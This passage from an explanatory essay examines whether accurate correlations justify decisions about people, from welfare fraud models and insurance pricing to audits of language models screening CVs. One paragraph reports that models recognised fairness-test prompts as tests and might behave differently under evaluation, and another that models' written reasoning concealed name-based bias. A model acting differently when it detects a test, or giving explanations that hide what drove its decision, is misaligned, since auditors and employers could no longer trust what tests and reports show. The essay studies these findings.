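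The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers then *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. They gave less weight to cases in which investigators had found problems with applications from people with a non-Western nationality, and more weight to such cases among people with a Western nationality.

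As an invented example, suppose investigators found problems in 40 of 100 files from one group and 20 of 100 from another, an average of 30%. If each problem file counts as 0.75 of a file in the first group and 1.5 files in the second, both groups have a weighted total of 30 problem files. Giving the other files weights of about 1.17 in the first group and 0.875 in the second brings each group's total back to 100. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat membership of the first group, or a proxy for it, as a warning sign.

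Reweighting appeared to solve the problem in tests on past cases. But when the city ran a pilot with about 1,600 new applications in 2023, the model was biased in a different direction. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones that needed investigation. The city ended the project.

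The pilot doesn't show why the bias changed direction. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones, or the weights may have fitted the test cases too closely. Equalising the share of problem files makes sense if investigators had been harsher on one group or had looked at its applications more often. But if the groups really differed, perhaps because newcomers found the Dutch forms harder to complete, the same weights would make the model learn a false pattern. Investigating a random sample of applications, with officials who didn't know the applicants' nationality, would have given the city better evidence of whether the groups really differed.

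Smart Check shows that a repair can pass a test on old data and still fail on new applicants. It is one small pilot, so it doesn't prove that reweighting fails in general. The city discovered the failure only because it ran a trial and measured the results by group.

### What does a repair cost?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute that fairness rules make predictions of crime worse, and they tested one such rule on the COMPAS data. They first trained a model without the rule to predict whether a defendant's COMPAS risk score was high or low. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labelled high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The model widened the gap, as the cut-off did in the hiring example.

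The researchers then imposed demographic parity, and the model's accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black defendants, whom the rule was meant to protect, and by 4.51% for everyone else. This does not show that the predictions became worse, because accuracy was measured against the risk score that the researchers had just found to be biased.

A comparison with later arrests is more informative. The article isn't consistent about which errors it calls false positives, but its conclusions fit only one reading. On that reading, the number of people rated high risk but not rearrested fell from 90 to 3, while the number rated low risk but rearrested rose from 231 to 421. With so few false alarms, the adjusted model presumably rated hardly anyone as high risk. That would make it equal, but of little use to a judge trying to tell dangerous defendants from harmless ones. The repair therefore made the model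 miss more rearrests, though nobody can say how many crimes it would have missed.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's second example, from an earlier study of American mortgages, is just as hard to interpret. A fairness rule reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points and raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494. Overall accuracy fell by about three points, and false positives rose by 362%. The label was whether a lender had approved the application, so a false positive here is an applicant the model accepted and a lender had rejected. Some of these people would have defaulted, and others were victims of the bias the rule was meant to correct. Repayment records could distinguish the two groups, but people who never got a loan don't have any.

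### Which repairs need causal assumptions?

Some repairs require only a better record of the outcome. For example, changing the label removed most of the measured bias in the health-cost tool, and nobody had to explain why the patients were sick. Similarly, an institution that has outcomes only for the people it selected, a problem known as selective labels, can correct for this by also selecting a random sample of those it would otherwise have passed over and recording their outcomes.

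A developer can apply demographic parity without causal knowledge, because it only requires equal approval rates across groups. DeDeo describes how to remove all correlation between predictions and a protected attribute while losing as little accuracy as possible. But he calls this "at best a near-term solution", because deciding which correlations to remove usually requires explaining them. His example is a scholarship committee that finds that physically fit students do better. The committee would have good reason to use fitness if it is a sign of persistence, but to ignore it if it shows only that a student grew up near a playground in a wealthy area.

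The remaining repairs depend on causal assumptions, even if their formulas don't contain any:

| Repair | What the developer has to assume or know |
|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, used to correct biased labels | How the errors in the labels arose, and that the groups are equally qualified |
| Reweighting, used to correct biased labels | That the gap in the labels comes from biased decisions or selection and not from a real difference |
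| Counterfactual fairness | Which features group membership affects, and how |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, and which of the effects are unfair |

A supporter of the correlation defence can therefore accept a better label or a random sample and still keep most of the defence. But if no better record is available, a developer who claims to have removed the bias is also making a claim about where it came from. The original model's accuracy is not evidence for that claim.

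## Is it wrong to act on a true correlation that injustice produced?

Sometimes the records contain no errors to correct. Suppose a bank knows exactly who repaid and its model is accurate for every group, but borrowers from one group default more often because employers have long turned them away or paid them less. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) expects such cases to matter more as institutions collect better data.

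A defender of the bank could argue as follows:

1. The bank did not cause the discrimination.
2. The difference in risk is real, so the bank is not misjudging anyone.
3. If the bank ignores the difference, somebody else has to pay for the extra defaults.
4. Making up for past injustice is the state's task.
5. Therefore the bank does nothing wrong by acting on the forecast.

This gives the correlation defence the moral reason it lacked for treating an accurate forecast as a fair basis for a decision. A bank that once refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods could not truthfully say that it played no part in the injustice, but many lenders could.

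### Who pays if an insurer ignores a real risk?

Insurers use the term *actuarial fairness* for setting each customer's price by her estimated risk. In *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, Herzog (2025) contrasts this with "solidaristic" insurance, in which people contribute regardless of their risk.

Hellman's main example is Amy, a woman whose partner abuses her. Amy is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, and leaving would not make her a good insurance risk, because abusers are especially likely to kill women who leave. An actuarially fair price for her life insurance is therefore higher than average.

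The cost to other people of ignoring a true correlation depends partly on how many customers are high risks. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. Twenty are victims of abuse, with expected claims of $600 a year each, and the other 980 have expected claims of $200 each. A single price of $208 would cover the expected claims. Compared with prices based on risk, each victim would save $392 and everyone else would pay $8 more. The defender is right that the cost moves to other people, but here it is very small. If 500 customers were high risks, the single price would be $400, and the low risks would pay double.

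Competition is a bigger problem. A rival could offer coverage for $200 to anyone with no history of abuse, and the first insurer might soon be left with only the 20 victims, at $600 each. Hellman accepts this and suggests a law that binds all insurers. She cites a count of 42 American states that prohibit at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. People with low risks might still go uninsured, but Herzog notes that the state can prevent this by making insurance compulsory.

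The defender has a point about the state, because one firm often cannot absorb these costs alone. That is a reason to regulate the whole market, but it doesn't show that the higher price was fair. Courts, police departments and welfare offices can't make the defender's argument, because they are part of the state.

Actuarial fairness also assumes that people should bear the cost of their own risks. This is plausible for a driver who speeds but much less so for Amy. Herzog's example is someone living in a poor neighbourhood where healthy food is hard to buy. A health insurer with her card data might classify her as choosing pleasure over health. To separate choices from circumstances, the insurer would need to know why she shops as she does, which the correlation between her purchases and claims does not show.

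Philosophers also disagree about whether fairness always requires treating different risks differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Eva thinks it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one was riskier. The entry offers airport security as a counterexample. Airports scan everyone's bags even though passengers are not equally likely to carry a weapon, and many people consider that fair.

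### Adding to an earlier wrong

Hellman's objection to the defender's argument accepts that the forecast is accurate and that the user did not cause the injustice. It runs:

1. An injustice has left someone with less money, worse health or fewer skills.
2. A decision-maker treats the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason to reject her or charge her more.
3. This makes her worse off still.
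4. The decision-maker is then partly responsible for the added harm, and so has a moral reason not to act in this way.

She calls this *compounding injustice*. Other reasons can outweigh this one, but Hellman thinks it is strong enough to rule out charging Amy the higher price. She also discusses Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because her school was unjustly underfunded. The duty may help Aliyah only if she is just slightly less qualified than her competitors.

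Whether a bank has this reason to avoid compounding an injustice depends on what produced the correlation. Hellman says the decision-maker should go by the best evidence available, even if it falls short of proof, and that the reason is stronger the more likely it is that injustice was the cause. But a bank that refuses to consider causes can't tell whether it is compounding an injustice. This directly challenges the claim that users of a model don't owe anyone an explanation of the causes.

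Changing the features may not solve the problem. In another of Hellman's examples, a lender worries that income reflects racial discrimination in hiring, so it uses machine learning to replace income with credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have affected all of these too. Hellman thinks machine learning could find predictors less affected by injustice, but only if developers look for them.

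Hellman's duty permits many harmless generalisations. An insurer that charges 18-year-old drivers more is not using the effects of an injustice, because their age is not the result of a wrong done to them. But Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, offers two cases that suggest the duty is too broad.

In one of Eidelson's examples, a company opens a shop wherever it finds unmet demand. It finds some in a neighbourhood where a robbery has left a competitor struggling. Opening there makes the robbery's effects worse for the victim, but Eidelson thinks that staying away would be badly directed charity. In the other example, a state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. Childhood abuse has made one prisoner more prone to violence, so he fails. The state would have used the same test in a world without child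 abuse, and Eidelson denies that it wrongs this prisoner more than others who are as badly off, as dangerous and as responsible for their situation.

Eidelson explains the unease about Amy differently, saying that an insurer that treats her abuse as one more pricing variable seems to accept the abuse as normal. Hellman was not persuaded, and suggested that her intuitions and Eidelson's may differ.

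The shop example seems the more damaging of the two, because it is hard to believe the company owes its competitor anything. Hellman can reply that the reason against opening is weak and easily outweighed. But then she needs to explain how strong it is in other cases. A bank that accepted the duty would still not know how many extra defaults to tolerate.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, thinks the examples are better explained by a simpler duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. If a man whom employers have discriminated against also drives recklessly, an insurer that charges him more for his driving isn't using the discrimination. Hellman's duty therefore does not apply, but the simpler duty still gives the insurer some reason to hesitate. A user who followed the simpler duty would not have to trace each correlation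 to its source, but would have to know who is badly off because of injustice.

### When inequality follows race or sex

Eidelson's own objection looks at the future instead of the past:

1. Inequality does extra damage when it follows a visible characteristic such as race or sex.
2. Choosing people by accurate forecasts tends to reproduce that pattern.
3. Institutions therefore have a reason not to rely on such forecasts alone.

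Some of the extra damage comes from stereotypes that confirm themselves. If employers expect members of a group to have fewer skills and avoid hiring them, members have less reason to acquire those skills. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks make this worse, because each person's bad luck also reduces what friends and relatives can offer one another.

Eidelson adds that selecting people by forecast favours the privileged more than selecting with perfect knowledge would. People from a disadvantaged group who would do very well tend to have less in common with people who succeeded before, so they look less promising beforehand. A firm that picks the candidates who look most likely to succeed will miss some of these people even if its data contains no errors.

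This objection explains some cases that Hellman's does not. A minimum height for prison guards excludes many women, although no injustice made women shorter. The objection also doesn't apply to most harmless generalisations, such as the link between brickwork permits and fires in New York, because they don't sustain a pattern of this kind.

But the objection depends on consequences, so it can support using the original forecast. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to lend to more Black applicants, many of whom then lose their homes. If that makes the overall pattern worse, his argument supports the stricter criteria. Anyone who relies on this objection has to estimate what each policy would do to borrowers, as with the lending rules that Liu and colleagues modelled.

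The objection also gives an odd reason for protecting the rejected applicant. Eidelson wants the law to protect her because her success would improve the pattern, even if the employer has not wronged her personally. That may be a good basis for policy, but it is not what most rejected applicants would complain about.

### Do people have a right to be treated as individuals?

A more familiar complaint is that acting on a correlation wrongs a person because it judges her by what other people did, when she has a right to be judged as an individual. Taken literally, that right would rule out nearly every generalisation. Insurers could not charge new drivers more, and doctors could not prescribe a drug because it had helped other patients.

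Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *We Are All Different* (2011) that even a person's own record is evidence only because of what usually happens with people who have similar records. On his account, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get. By that standard, a model with hundreds of features might do better than a loan officer who looks at three.

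Eidelson's book *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) puts more emphasis on choice. On his account, treating someone as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and not assuming that she is less able than others to make her own choices. This view permits the use of statistics, but it would count against a bank that let a borrower's address outweigh ten years of prompt payments.

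The British exam grades of 2020 fail on either account. Final school exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers proposed. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, explains that the algorithm gave too much weight to a school's past results. If a school had never produced an A*, the top grade, none of its students could get one, however good their work was. On average, grades rose at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods.

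But the bank in the hardest case could pass both tests. It may have carefully examined each borrower's own income, debts and payments. Discrimination has made those records worse, and examining each borrower's more closely will not change the forecast.

### Should institutions predict at all?

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan object to the whole practice in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use *predictive optimisation* for systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them on that basis. Their argument has roughly this form:

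1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, efficient and fair.
2. The claims fail for reasons that recur from one system to another.
3. Redesigning the systems does not easily remove these problems.
4. Developers should therefore have to show that a system is justified before anyone uses it.

Several of the recurring problems, such as a poor label or new cases that differ from the old ones, violate the four conditions for relying on a forecast. Another problem is that nobody can predict some social outcomes well. Wang and colleagues studied eight important applications, including COMPAS, and concluded that their criticisms applied to all of them.

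In the hardest case, the label is sound and the forecasts are accurate, so many of these problems don't arise. But people still have no good way to contest a decision. A borrower can correct a false entry in her file, but against a true correlation she could only argue that she is an exception, and the bank would have to consider evidence that the model didn't use. If it did this for everyone, it would lose much of the speed and low cost that made the model attractive.

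The argument does not rule out harmless generalisations. A program that reads envelopes does not predict anyone's future, so the definition excludes it. Medicare's model for choosing surgery patients falls under the definition, but its developers could try to meet the burden of proof. It would be fair to demand the same of human officials, who also make poor predictions and are often hard to challenge.

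### Do the records show people as they are?

Some of this disagreement comes from assumptions that people make before they look at the data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian named two of them in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016). "What you see is what you get" assumes that records are essentially accurate. "We're all equal" assumes that groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so unequal records reflect unequal treatment or poor measurement. They argued that an institution can treat people with similar records alike under the first assumption, but should aim for similar results across groups under the second.

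Suppose applicants from group A average 70 on an admissions test and those from group B average 60. One applicant from A scores 70 and one from B scores 65.

| Assumption | True ability, applicant from A | True ability, applicant from B | Stronger applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores show people as they are | 70 | 65 | A |
| The groups are alike, and the test takes 10 points from everyone in B | 70 | 75 | B |

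The file of scores is the same in both rows, so it can't be used to tell which assumption is right. University grades might be useful for this, but only if one assumes that they reflect students as they are.

When the label is sound, both sides can agree that group B defaults more often. Someone who believes that the groups are alike may mean that they would repay equally often if they had had equal chances. A bank reasonably cares about whether it will get its money back, so it has reason to base its forecast on the groups' actual default rates. A university that wants to find talent may care more about what an applicant could do with good teaching. The data can't settle whether an institution ought to reward expected results or potential.

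### What officials and the public objected to

American car insurers have had to defend a correlation of this kind for decades, because they use credit scores to set prices. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the policymakers who resisted the insurers. The policymakers objected when the scores did not match their ideas of good and bad behaviour, or when the explanation for the correlation suggested that people were paying for something that was not their fault. They therefore wanted exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website.

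Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, then surveyed 1,095 American adults. They rated how fair it would be for car insurers and lenders to use 16 kinds of data each, after reading that statistical analysis had shown all of the data to be predictive. These are the shares who called a use somewhat or very fair:

| Data | For car insurance | For loans |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
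| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |

Many respondents evidently did not think prediction was enough. People who approved of a use mostly explained why the link made sense to them, for example that someone who pays other bills on time will probably repay a loan. Those who disapproved often complained that the data lumped together people who deserved different treatment. One wrote about insurers' use of night-driving data, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

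Some respondents objected to being judged by averages, but Kiviat thinks the complaint was usually the narrower one that a group mixed blameless people with blameworthy ones. About half accepted the use of data on hard braking and sharp turns, even though it also puts drivers into groups.

A survey can't show that a practice is wrong, and this one didn't cover which customers would pay more. It does show that the correlation defence leaves out something many people expect from a fair price. But a causal story can be false, as Hoffman's was. During the dispute over credit scores, insurers repeatedly said the scores were a sign of personal responsibility. That story makes the price seem deserved, but it may be wrong about a driver whose debts came from a hospital bill or years of discrimination.

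### Can developers blame the data?

In June 2020, a program that sharpens blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He added that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. His comments led to a bitter dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team.

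LeCun was right that the choice of photographs matters. But Stinson argues that people who blame the data confuse where a bias enters a system with who is responsible for it. Whoever chose a collection of mostly white faces could have chosen a different one.

Correcting the data is also not always possible. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then took too long to hire enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two more weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, and as Stinson points out, "fixing" it would have meant giving the children new names. The boards could have filled the classes in random order instead.

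The bank with accurate records is in the same position. Its data needs no correction, so any remedy has to come from other choices. Developers and their clients choose the label and the features, and into the early 1970s some American lenders used race as a feature. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) reports one system that gave applicants seven points for being white, four for being Hispanic and none for being Black. The institution that uses the forecast also decides whether a low score means a refusal, a higher price or a smaller loan.

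Stinson judges such choices using the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness and negligence. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they should have known about the risk but did not. Before Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, a hospital that used cost to measure patients' needs may have been negligent at worst. A hospital that has read the study and still does so is reckless, even though it did nothing to make its Black patients poorer or sicker.

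## Does the defence hold for language models?

The maker of the health tool could replace cost with a better label, but language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini have no single label to replace. An employer can ask one of these models to score a CV even though nobody trained it on records of who did the job well. Its abilities come from text that people wrote for other purposes, and from later training in which developers deliberately change how it behaves.

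### Two stages of training

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) in an enormous collection of text. The next word serves as the label, so the best prediction is again a frequency. If "the nurse took off" comes before "her" nine times as often as before "his" in the collection, a well-trained model will give "her" nine times the probability of "his" after that phrase. "It only finds correlations" therefore fairly describes the goal of this stage.

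Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on feedback. People, or another model, judge which answers are better, and the training makes such answers more likely. Many developers also add a penalty, of strength β, that stops the model from moving too far from its pretrained state. For a question with the answers "yes" and "no", the ideal result is

odds of "yes" after = odds of "yes" before × exp[(reward for "yes" − reward for "no") / β].

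Suppose the question is whether to interview each of two equally qualified applicants, one from group A and the other from group B.

| | Chance of "yes", A | Chance of "yes", B |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 60% | 50% |
| Feedback doubles the odds for both | 75% | 67% |
| Feedback doubles the odds for A and triples them for B | 75% | 75% |
| Feedback doubles the odds for A and quadruples them for B | 75% | 80% |

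If the feedback doesn't depend on group, A's odds stay 1.5 times B's, so the model keeps the inherited gap. If rejecting someone from B is scored as slightly worse than rejecting someone from A, the gap can disappear or reverse. This could happen without anyone planning it, if the people giving feedback feel a little uncomfortable when a model turns down members of B. Real training follows the formula only roughly.

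The correlation defence also relies on accuracy, which is harder to show for a language model than for a credit model. A lender can report how often its model predicted repayment correctly. A language model's exam results and its success at predicting words don't show that the people it recommends will be good at a job. An employer would have to test that separately, and would then face the usual problems with labels.

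In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) did part of such a test. They wrote 210 CVs with known qualifications for 14 jobs and gave them to four models. The models' numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than their pass-or-fail decisions did. However, the study used qualifications on paper, which are not the same as performance at work.

### Do language models understand causes?

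Pearl argued that observations alone cannot settle causal questions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this limit for models that learn from text. A scientist can work out from measurements that altitude affects temperature, but a language model can read it in an encyclopedia. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are repeating correlations between causal facts in their training text. If so, the models will also repeat false causal claims, such as Hoffman's explanation of death rates.

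*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any system that keeps making good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. This is a reason to expect a sufficiently capable system to do more than recite its training data.

Suppose a system predicts a disease from patients' temperatures, then everyone takes a drug that lowers their temperature by one degree. If the disease causes fever, the system must treat a reading of 38 as it used to treat 39. If fever causes the disease, it should treat 38 the same as before. A system that responds correctly to every change of this kind must distinguish these two cases, so an observer could work out the causal structure from its decisions.

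The proof assumes that the system's decisions don't affect the outcome, so it doesn't cover a bank whose interest rates cause defaults. It also doesn't show that any existing language model is robust enough for the theorem to apply. A hiring model that works only in familiar conditions may not need a causal model.

Recent experiments show that the best models can do much more than recite. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated worlds with hidden causal structures, where they could collect data and run experiments. Nine of 17 models reached at least 96% accuracy on yes-or-no and similar causal questions in at least one set-up. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% on harder tasks, such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. It got 49% on a larger set of such tasks when it had to guess without data.

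The models did less well when they had to decide what to investigate. In another set of tasks, a model had 15 experiments to find a repair for a failing production system, such as a greenhouse. Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles of about 25 controls at random, so knowledge from text was unreliable. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 53% of cases. A simple procedure that ranked the controls by correlation and then tested them succeeded in 51%, so correlations were a good starting point for experiments. No model succeeded in more than 6% of cases when a treatment helped one subgroup but harmed another and a second fault also needed repair.

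Open-ended questions about what might have been are harder to grade. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.62 out of 100. On a measure of whether the text of an answer supported each of its causal steps, GPT-5.5 scored 73 on scientific questions but 57 on historical and social ones. Another GPT model graded the answers, and stronger models have appeared since, so the top score does not show the most that language models can do.

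"It only finds correlations" therefore no longer accurately describes the best language models. But a model that can reason about causes in an experiment may not do so when it scores a CV, and it may still respond to the applicant's name because of associations it learned from text.

### Associations inherited from text

Researchers found such associations before chatbots existed. Earlier language systems gave similar embeddings, or lists of numbers, to words used in similar contexts. The Word Embedding Association Test, which *Bias in AI systems* describes, compares these lists. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, the association is

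s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B.

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues applied such measures to embeddings learned from web text. Occupations whose names were more closely associated with female words tended to have a larger share of women in American employment statistics. A defender could rightly say that the embeddings had simply recorded a fact about the labour market, but the share of engineers who are women is a poor reason to mark down a particular woman who applies for an engineering job.

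Similar associations remain in much newer models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied the test to models that anyone can download and found large gender associations, of 1.01 to 1.45 standard deviations.

Later training can make inherited prejudice harder to see. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English, even when race was not mentioned. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that the same work found models responded more kindly when a prompt stated a person's race than when dialect only implied it. A developer who tested only prompts that stated race could have concluded that the problem was solved.

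### What hiring audits have found

Most audits of hiring models swap the names on applications, as studies of human employers do. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reports on an early audit of language models, in which three models showed the familiar kind of bias, ranking CVs differently by applicants' perceived race and gender.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job adverts, answering yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.

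The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference is 2.12% of all pairs, compared with a gap of 1.6 percentage points in the field experiment on human employers that Gao and colleagues copied. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results could be due to chance, given the number of models tested.

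The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with complete results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newest, showed no clear gap by race or gender. The results suggest a reversal over time, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023.

Other audits have reached different results even for that model. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women about 0.45 points more and Black men 0.30 points less. If an employer accepted only scores of 80 or more, this would raise Black women's chances by 1.7 percentage points compared with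 White men's, and lower Black men's by 1.4. An audit that combined men and women could miss much of this, because Black women's advantage would partly offset Black men's disadvantage.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for each of 700 job descriptions. He presented every pair twice, swapping the male and female names. Across 30,690 decisions, the models chose the CV with the female name 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. But when the models rated each CV separately, women's advantage was negligible.

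Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found the opposite when they asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries. They gave 2,484 realistic CVs male and female names, titles and pronouns, and added wording typical of each gender, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. Every model gave men higher estimates, by between 0.98% and 2.82% on average. Part of the gap came from the wording. Where the name, title and pronouns alone had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

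| Model | Task | Who did better | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Accept or reject for a phone interview | Men | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | Score a CV from 0 to 100 | Women | VoxDev |
| GPT-3.5 | Estimate a salary | Men | Keita and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | Choose between two CVs | Women | Rozado |
| GPT-4o-mini | Estimate a salary | Men | Keita and colleagues |

The audits also used different CVs and prompts, so the task may not explain every difference in their results. Still, an employer couldn't safely use GPT-4o-mini's choices between candidates to predict which group its salary estimates would favour. A woman might be more likely than a man to get the job but still be offered a lower salary.

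### Newer models and more realistic prompts

The newer models in two 2026 audits changed their answers little when names changed. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The results weakly suggested that the models rated applicants with Black names higher, by about 0.05 on a five-point scale.

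Being first in a list of four improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest effect of race, though the estimates were too imprecise to show that order mattered more. Roy and colleagues similarly found that names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes, had little or no effect, but that order changed which of two CVs the models chose. The models Rozado tested also tended to choose the first CV. An order effect isn't discrimination if the order is random, but if an employer lists applicants by surname or application date, it could put one group at a disadvantage, as happened with the Toronto school classes.

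A model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented identical profiles under names that signalled different races, the models always ranked them equal. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This doesn't prove that the models had a preference that the test failed to reveal, because they also gave equal ranks to profiles that differed only in a hobby. But obvious tests may reveal little. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, they still found no racial penalty in hiring, and could rule out one larger than about 0.05 places. They couldn't rule out penalties of that size in lending or triage.

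Realistic details in a prompt can bring bias back even when a model is told not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found very little bias when they used simple prompts with such an instruction. They then kept the instruction but added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates and women. College names could have a similar effect as proxies for race. The models' written reasoning justified the decisions in neutral-sounding terms and didn't reveal the bias, so a developer can't rely on a model's own explanation to show that a name made no difference.

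Other contexts can disadvantage women and minorities. *Linguistic Triggers* tested six open-weight models with different wordings of job adverts. Adverts that stressed traits such as competitiveness lowered women's scores, with an effect of 0.309 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way. Coded language that suggested some people were unwelcome lowered non-White candidates' scores much more, by 0.646 to 0.758. These effects came mainly from prompts that stated the candidate's group, so they may be weaker for ordinary CVs.

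### Why the text alone does not decide the result

Many language models favour women and Black applicants, which would be strange if they simply reproduced the prejudices in their training text. Later training is a plausible explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest that it first pushed models past neutrality, then brought them closer to it as the methods improved. The VoxDev article also suggests that efforts to remove bias may have overcompensated.

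None of these audits tested the explanation directly, which would require giving the same hiring task to a model before and after its later training. The newer models also differ from GPT-3.5-turbo in size and training text. But Karvonen and Marks showed that a developer can change the result without changing the training text. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between prompts about one group and prompts about another, then shifted this part of the activity to the midpoint between the groups as the model ran. The gap in interview rates fell to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below one. Performance on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for some models and by up to 3.7% for others.

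Developers are still far from controlling bias reliably. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each stage of training may amplify, preserve or reduce bias, and that nobody can yet predict which. Human feedback can add the biases of the people who give it. Changing the data isn't a simple solution either. Making women 30% of the engineers in a program's training pictures is not enough to make women 30% of the engineers in the pictures it produces.

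Some fixes don't change the model. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly produced white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the association between CEOs and white men remained in the model, and a request in a different form might still reveal it.

### Is the model a mirror of society?

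Developers could defend a biased language model by saying that it reflects what people have written. They could argue that they didn't write the text, and that society has to change before the model can. They might add that a company that tries to correct the model imposes its own values on millions of users.

The defence is reasonable for a pretrained model that a research group releases so that others can study the text it was trained on. Removing the prejudice would defeat that purpose, just as it would if a historian removed it from old newspapers. The defence is poor for a commercial assistant, because its developer has already trained it to be polite, to refuse some requests and to give answers that people prefer. An association that remains after this training is partly the result of the developer's decisions about what to change.

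The worry about imposing values is serious, and it also applies to leaving the associations in place. Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers judge whether a model should use a correlation by four standards: whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether it causes harm. An association between women's names and lower salaries may hold on new data and still be irrelevant and harmful. A developer has to decide which standards matter more, and keeping the association is one such decision.

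A better excuse is that the developer didn't know about the bias, or had no good way to remove it. The audits make this believable in some cases, because gaps appeared or reversed when researchers changed the task or added a few lines about a company, and no developer can test every prompt that employers will write. The excuse is much weaker for a common use such as screening CVs, where name-swapping tests are easy to run and researchers have published many of them. Under Stinson's distinction, a developer who sells a model for hiring without running such tests is negligent, and one who finds a large gap and sells the model anyway is reckless.

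Employers share the responsibility, because they write the prompt, choose whether the model rates candidates or compares them, and decide what to do with the answer. Before rejecting anyone, an employer can run the same applications again with the names swapped and the order reversed, even if it doesn't know what was in the training text.

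## Does the law accept the defence?

A rejected applicant can bring two kinds of discrimination claim under American law. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but shuts out one group more than another without a good enough reason. The correlation defence matters most in disparate-impact cases, because an employer can justify the rule by showing that it predicts something relevant to the job.

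### Diplomas at a power company

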